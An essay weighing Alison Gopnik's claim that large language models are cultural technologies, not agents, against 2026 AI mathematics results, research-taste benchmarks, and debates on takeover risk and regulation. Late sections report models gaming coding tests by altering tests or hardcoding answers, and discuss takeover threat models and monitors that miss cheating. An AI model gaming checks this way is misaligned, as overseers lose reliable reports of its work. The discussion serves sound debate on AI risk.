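Gopnik has named two things that would count against her view. She asked for original experiments when she talked to Cowen in October 2025, and she named independent exploring and rethinking in remarks that the John Templeton Foundation reported from Los Angeles in March 2026.

A two-year-old easily passes the March test but fails the October one, because adults already know what she discovers about spoons. A model that planned an original experiment for technicians to carry out could pass the October test without exploring anything on its own. If Cowen was right about biology, AI may already have passed the October test when Gopnik proposed it, depending on how much of the design came from the models rather than the biologists.

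The March test is also too easy if read loosely. A robot vacuum cleaner can explore a flat, make a map and correct it after someone moves the sofa, but no one thinks it is as intelligent as a toddler. Gopnik presumably means a system that works out new theories of how things behave and decides for itself what to investigate. The test would not settle much unless she spelled this out.

### The mathematics of 2026

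On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open mathematical problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, and that 63 percent of the 372 results were full solutions. Each took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing.

One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than the standard methods do is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect a fast method to exist. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code in this sense is a way of writing information with built-in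 redundancy, so that a quick test can catch errors. She added that it was neither the long code nor the short code, which were both already familiar in the field.

This is fairly direct evidence on the question Gopnik put to Cowen, because the model built a new piece of apparatus. Moshkovitz also found the paper "so horribly written" that no one could read it without AI help, so it's hard to see the proof as just the kind of text that human raters like.

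Another result is even harder to describe as a summary. The ordinary way to multiply two tables of numbers with $n$ rows and $n$ columns takes about $n^3$ steps, and researchers had spent decades lowering the exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls hearing colleagues express "extreme confidence" that the true exponent was 2, so a faithful summary of expert opinion would have given 2 as the answer. OpenAI's October release included a method with exponent 9/4, and in November the company proved that no method can do better.

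The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. If $\pi(n)$ is the number of primes up to $n$, it is equivalent to saying that for some constant $C$ and every $n \geq 2$,

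$$\left|\pi(n)-\int_2^n \frac{dt}{\ln t}\right| \leq C\sqrt{n}\,\ln n$$

The integral is the number of primes you would expect if each number $t$ had a $1/\ln t$ chance of being prime, so the actual count is never far from that estimate. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof.

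People contributed different amounts to these results. Alpöge steered Claude towards a combination of ideas he had seen work in a simpler setting, and Claude then found steps that astonished him. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. So New Savanna's division of labour, with a person searching widely and a model filling in details, describes the Riemann proof better than the October results, although someone other than the model had posed the October problems too.

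It is less clear how much new insight the Riemann proof contains. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prized such problems partly because a solution would seem to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams writes that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether its ideas will carry over to other areas. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reduces the argument to thirteen statements that it does not prove.

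Automated checking weakens Gopnik's argument about truth. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting, while several without one had. A model can produce true results without a baby's interest in truth if it works with a program that rejects every false step. Such programs are much harder to find outside mathematics and software.

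These results overturn the claim that large models only summarise what people have already found out. Gopnik told Eagleman that the models can't find anything that isn't "just an extrapolation from what people have already done". Every theorem is an extrapolation in the sense that it follows from axioms people have accepted, but that is as true of mathematicians' theorems as of the models'.

Her claims about children hold up much better. Eagleman estimates that a language model is trained on a thousand lifetimes' worth of reading, and the 2026 proofs don't explain how a child learns so much from so little. They also don't bear on physical exploration. Given Moravec's paradox, we would expect machines to master number theory before physical tasks such as tidying a playroom.

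### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

The October test required experiments, and the closest evidence comes from research on AI. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research tasks of the kind that leading AI companies work on. The model chose an experiment, a separate coding program ran it and reported the result, and the model then chose the next one. Using the same coding program throughout separated the choice of experiments from skill at writing code. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

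The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half the computing to reach the same score. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. This meets much of the October test, because the model designed experiments and drew conclusions from results that it couldn't look up. But the problem was set in advance, the experiments ran on computers, and beating an expert's score doesn't necessarily mean finding something that no one knew.

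Models do less well when they have to judge what is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers largely agreed. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preference 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers.

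In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025, then compared these with what the same fields published in 2026. The models did about as well as human researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both studies score models against human choices, so a model with better ideas than the researchers would score poorly. The result is also a little awkward for Gopnik's view of models as imitators, because an imitator ought to be good at predicting what people will do next, and the models fell short at this.

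Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). The way developers train reasoning models would help explain the gap, since a program can check a million attempts at a proof but not a million research agendas. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to work for anything you can definitely test. Yudkowsky includes making better AI, so very large changes would be possible even if the gap lasted.

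### Whether the category mistake depends on ability

Gopnik's view that large models aren't agents depends on whether they have certain abilities, such as exploring and revising their beliefs, and not on how well they do at everything else. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than a kitten, but only the kitten is an agent. If her argument is that calling a large model an agent is a category mistake, then neither the Riemann proof nor any other result could count against it. She can't hold it in quite that form, because she has said what would change her mind.

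The proofs make the library comparison less convincing. Gopnik can still call the models a cultural technology by comparing them to market prices instead, but she would have to stop saying that they can't find anything new.

TasteVal is more relevant to the question of agency than the Riemann hypothesis is. A model that plans an experiment, reads the result and uses it to plan the next one does several things that Farrell and colleagues say agents do, even if its environment is a computer. It's a stretch to say the same of a library or a price. But the researchers gave the model in TasteVal its problem, and Farrell and colleagues also expect an agent to set itself new goals.

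## Her answers on AI risk and regulation

Some people fear that developers will build an AI system far more intelligent than any human, and that it will pursue its own goals and take control. Gopnik thinks this fear repeats the golem story. The John Templeton Foundation reports that at the Los Angeles salon she called that story "a distraction from the real worries". She described the imagined AI as "a smarter nerd than the smart nerds in Silicon Valley", which people expect to take over the world because it is so clever.

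Well before she began calling AI a cultural technology, Gopnik (2019) wrote in *What AI Is Still Far From Figuring Out* that AI was unlikely to lead to either immortality or the end of the world, at least in the near future.

### What the takeover story assumes

An AI takeover would require an agent, and Gopnik says current models aren't agents. It would also require intelligence to be something a machine can keep gaining until it can outwit everyone. She disputed this in a 2024 conversation with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, which Belshaw quotes at length in *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence*. She repeated that there are many different abilities, which trade off against each other, and said that many people, including clever people in technology, instead imagine intelligence as a "mysterious substance" that brings power to whoever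 has more of it.

Such trade-offs make it less likely that one machine will be best at everything, but a takeover wouldn't require that. A system that was very good at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers could do enormous damage even if it was very bad at simple physical tasks.

Gopnik also told Mitchell that intelligent creatures don't generally try to get all the power and resources they can. Animals with large brains tend to be more cooperative, with longer childhoods and more adults helping to raise the young. She thinks a better model is homeostasis, or keeping things stable enough to survive. Even a brine shrimp tries only to eat enough and avoid predators, not to get all the krill in the ocean.

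It isn't clear how far this carries over to machines. Evolution shaped these animals, and a shrimp couldn't get all the krill even if it wanted to. Humans are very cooperative, but mostly with one another, and they have still driven many other species to extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so a system that plans well may seek them whatever its goal is. His argument doesn't depend on intelligence making machines greedy.

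### The harms she does worry about

In *Alison Gopnik on Child Development, Elderhood, Caregiving, and A.I.*, an episode of the Santa Fe Institute's *Complexity* podcast apparently from early 2023, Garfield asked Gopnik about the pace of change. She described an experiment in which people rated a made-up technology as more beneficial if they were told it was invented before they were born rather than after. This suggests that some fear of new technology is just a reaction to its newness. But Gopnik doesn't think people should stop worrying. She added that the effect could work the other way, because people who grew up with cars take for granted the deaths and pollution that cars cause.

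Misinformation is her main example. Gopnik told Eagleman that Marie Antoinette never said "let them eat cake", and that the line was a meme from the underground pamphlets of revolutionary France. Large models can likewise pass on the racism, sexism and falsehoods in the text people have written. People gradually found ways to limit the damage from print. Newspapers had editors who decided what was reliable enough to publish, journalists developed professional standards, and libel laws let people sue over lies. She sees new norms starting to form among children who tell each other that a particular YouTube site is full of nonsense.

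The Templeton report lists, as work still to be done, legal rules like those on libel and liability that would make clear who is responsible for misinformation. Gopnik's view helps a little with this, because if a chatbot is a medium and not a speaker, the company that runs it can't blame the chatbot. It is harder to see what would replace the editor. A newspaper prints the same page for everyone, so an editor can check it beforehand and readers can complain about it afterwards. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and often nobody else sees it.

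She told Garfield that much of the trouble online comes from advertising, because a business that sells people's attention will amplify whatever catches it. Wikipedia is mostly reliable, and she suspects this is because a non-profit runs it. She would like to see more cultural technologies run like public libraries or utilities. She also mentioned experiments by David Rand and Gordon Pennycook, who found that people shared less misinformation if they first had to judge the accuracy of another article.

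Her second concern is that the people who write, draw and investigate may not get paid. Publishers and authors need each other, but each side gains by paying the other as little as possible. She told Eagleman that small ads and weather reports used to pay for investigative journalism and arts criticism in local newspapers, a strange arrangement that collapsed once everything went digital.

Copyright was the solution for print, but it protects only an author's wording. ChatGPT can explain what Gopnik would say about children's learning without copying a sentence from her books, because its training text included them. Eagleman mentioned "digital dividends", under which an author whose work contributed 0.1 percent of an answer would get a few pennies. Gopnik called the problem "really tricky" and didn't endorse a particular scheme. Each book's share of an answer would be hard to calculate because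 training blends the influence of millions of texts.

She seems less worried about jobs. She told Garfield that most American jobs are in services such as teaching, healthcare and cutting hair, and that work that involves caring for people will be much harder for machines to do. She said that the people most anxious about losing their jobs to GPT work in the information economy, and that they also do most of the talking about it.

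### Whether cheaper models will spread control

Gopnik told Eagleman that it was dangerous for a few big companies to have a monopoly on large models. Eagleman said he had "no worries about that". DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had reportedly built a strong model for six million dollars instead of billions, and he expected costs to keep falling. He pointed out that only a few people once owned a printing press, but now there is a printer on everyone's desk.

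Gopnik thought he was partly right. But all these systems depend on pretraining, the expensive first stage of learning from a huge collection of text. She said DeepSeek seemed to have taken advantage of pretraining that others had done. For example, a company can train its own model on the answers of a more expensive one. She said the question of who ends up in control was therefore still important, both politically and economically.

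They could both be right, because the cost of matching last year's best model can fall while the cost of building this year's keeps rising. Most people would then have a good model, but a few companies would still have the best ones. How much that matters depends on what the best models can do that the others can't. The difference may be small for writing a job application, but it could be very large for finding security holes in other people's software.

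### The electrical code and the hot-dog stand

Gopnik's favourite comparison for AI regulation is the regulation of electricity. She imagines someone in 1900 proposing to run wires that can start fires through everyone's wooden house. It sounds mad, and she says a lot of houses did burn down at first. Then insurers insisted on circuit breakers, which cut off the current when too much flows, and builders had to follow a thick book of wiring rules. She told Eagleman that the electrical code was in a way as important as electricity itself, though nobody thinks of it as a great human invention.

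In Los Angeles she compared AI companies to hot-dog stands. Anyone who wants to open a stand has to satisfy all sorts of regulations, so she argued that it is not extreme to ask the same of an AI company. She called this "boring but straightforward" and said the rules had to come through the legislative process. She would seek advice from historians, psychologists and political scientists who know how print, markets and bureaucracies affected earlier societies.

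Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also compare AI to electricity, and reject treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent.

The electrical code works because engineers understand why wires overheat, so an inspector can look at the wiring and tell whether it is safe. Nobody can yet inspect a large model that way. The code was also written after the fires, which people could learn from because each one destroyed a limited number of buildings and the survivors could see what went wrong. Those who fear a takeover think the first serious mistake with AI might be too big to recover from. If they are right, the history of electricity is a poor guide, but Gopnik disputes their view.

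### The objection in Los Angeles

The salon took place in a week of heavy news coverage of the US military using AI to help plan attacks and to power autonomous weapons. According to the Templeton report, several guests said afterwards that Gopnik might be underestimating the risks of AI systems that influence life-and-death decisions. She replied that she didn't mean to play down the stakes, since cultural technologies have often destabilised societies. She was concerned that the popular stories direct attention to the wrong dangers.

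This doesn't fully answer the guests. An army can give a faulty program too much influence over its choice of targets without anyone thinking the program has a mind. That is a danger of a technology, the kind Gopnik says people should worry about. But the report's list of areas for new law covers only creators' pay, responsibility for misinformation, and the power of a few companies. Her call for regulation could easily extend to weapons, though rules about libel and copyright wouldn't help much.

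### Raising a machine like a child

Gopnik takes seriously the question of what to do if people ever build real artificial agents. *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, her column for the Association for Psychological Science from the days of GPT-3, discusses the alignment problem, which is how to make sure that an AI system's goals fit human goals. The obvious approach is to train the system to recognise what people want and help them get it.

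She sees two difficulties with this. The first is that people often don't know what they want, or want things that conflict. For example, she had to turn off the internet to finish the column, because she found scrolling through the news irresistible even though it made her miserable. The second is that a truly intelligent system would notice when the world had changed and revise its goals. She doubts that we would want "robot Stepford Wives", machines that bury their own wishes and convince us of their obedience.

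She argues that parents have always had this problem. They want their children to share their values, but the children will live in a different world and will need to change or even reject some of those values. Caregivers pass on what earlier generations learned and give children a protected place to experiment. Gopnik told Garfield that when care is unpredictable or resources are scarce, children seem to develop faster and move sooner from exploring to exploiting.

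She also thinks care differs from a bargain. Many moral theories start from independent people who trade off their interests, but a baby has nothing to offer in return. A parent comes to treat the child's interests as part of their own. According to *Raising Artificial Intelligences Like Children*, she told the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang that these relationships are extremely important to people but nearly invisible in economics. Her column recommends his novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, in which people raise intelligent software and must work out when to guide it and when to let it decide for itself.

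In the conversation Belshaw quotes, Gopnik called caregiving a metaphor and said we aren't close to raising AI systems like humans. Her account of caregiving doesn't yet amount to a method either. She writes that caregivers "somehow" produce autonomous people with roughly the right values, and she told Garfield she was still studying how care works.

Children also differ from AI systems in ways that weaken the comparison. They become attached to the people who look after them, and they are small and weak for years. A teenager who rejects their parents' values can usually do only limited harm, but a powerful AI system could run as thousands of copies, all of which might reject the same values at once. Gopnik counts some freedom to reject values as part of a successful upbringing, while many alignment researchers are trying to prevent that freedom in powerful machines. Her approach seems more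 promising for deciding how much freedom to give a system that has already proved trustworthy than for making one trustworthy.

### Doing harm without a childlike mind

The writer Ian Leslie interviewed Gopnik on his podcast *The Ruffian*, probably in 2025, since they discussed her recent paper on cultural technology. Leslie introduces the episode, *Alison Gopnik On Whether the AIs Can Think For Themselves*, by asking whether an AI agent might "just decide to destroy us", or whether this is completely the wrong way to think about it. In Gopnik's view, it is the wrong way to think about current models, because only an agent can decide to do something.

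A system can do harm without deciding anything as a person would, and Gopnik's own column contains a good example. She retells Bostrom's story of a machine that is trained to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything into paperclips, including its owners. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths argues that something like this is already happening to our attention. Social media algorithms maximise engagement, and frightening or outrageous posts hold people's attention better than calm analysis. These algorithms don't explore the world as a two-year-old does, but they cause harm because they are good at achieving a goal that leaves out much of what people care about.

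The same can happen when developers run a large model as an agent, sometimes for hours at a time. Even if the model never invents a goal, it can pursue its assigned one in ways that nobody wanted. Training on human writing does little to prevent this, because people have written a great deal about lying, sabotage and golems. A model that only imitates could still act out the story that Gopnik calls a distraction.

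There is some evidence of this in language models. Some models have cheated when asked to write a program that passes a set of tests, for example by changing the tests or by writing code that gives the right answers only for the cases tested. This is much less serious than a takeover, but it is a problem with how a system acts when given a job, and neither an editor nor a libel law would have caught it.

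If Gopnik is right that larger models of the same kind won't become agents, the risk of a takeover should stay low as they grow. But if models are safe mainly because of what they still can't do, the risk will rise as they improve.

### Whether both views can be right

Mitchell divides the debate into a camp that sees language models as intelligent agents and one that sees them as cultural technologies. Like Gopnik, she points out that it would be strange to say a library "knows" things. The two camps do disagree about whether a model has a mind.

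For questions of risk, though, a system can be both a cultural technology and an agent. The first term explains where its abilities came from and how it might change society, while the second describes what it does when someone gives it a task and the means to carry it out. A cookbook, for example, is a cultural technology, but a robot that reads it and works the stove can burn the house down even though people wrote every recipe.

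In a passage from her essay *Stone Soup AI* that Willison (2025) quotes, Gopnik rejects the idea that models are "individual intelligent agents, analogous to human agents". Her wording does not rule out a system that is quite unlike a human agent but still pursues a goal well enough to be dangerous.

The claim that worrying about agents is a distraction is harder to defend. It could be true, since legislators have limited time, but Gopnik gives no evidence that the fear of superintelligence has held up laws on misinformation or creators' pay. Some of her remedies would help with both kinds of risk. Making companies liable for the harm their models cause, whether a false accusation or a deleted database, would give them a reason to test those models more carefully. Spreading control more widely is less clearly helpful, because a safety code is harder to enforce when thousands of organisations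 can run a powerful agent.

Gopnik's circuit breaker may be the best comparison for safeguards on AI agents. A breaker cuts off the current even if nobody knows what caused the fault, and a monitor could in principle stop an agent even if nobody has settled whether it has a mind. But a breaker has to detect the fault, and a monitor that checks only test results can't distinguish a program that passes by cheating from one that works.
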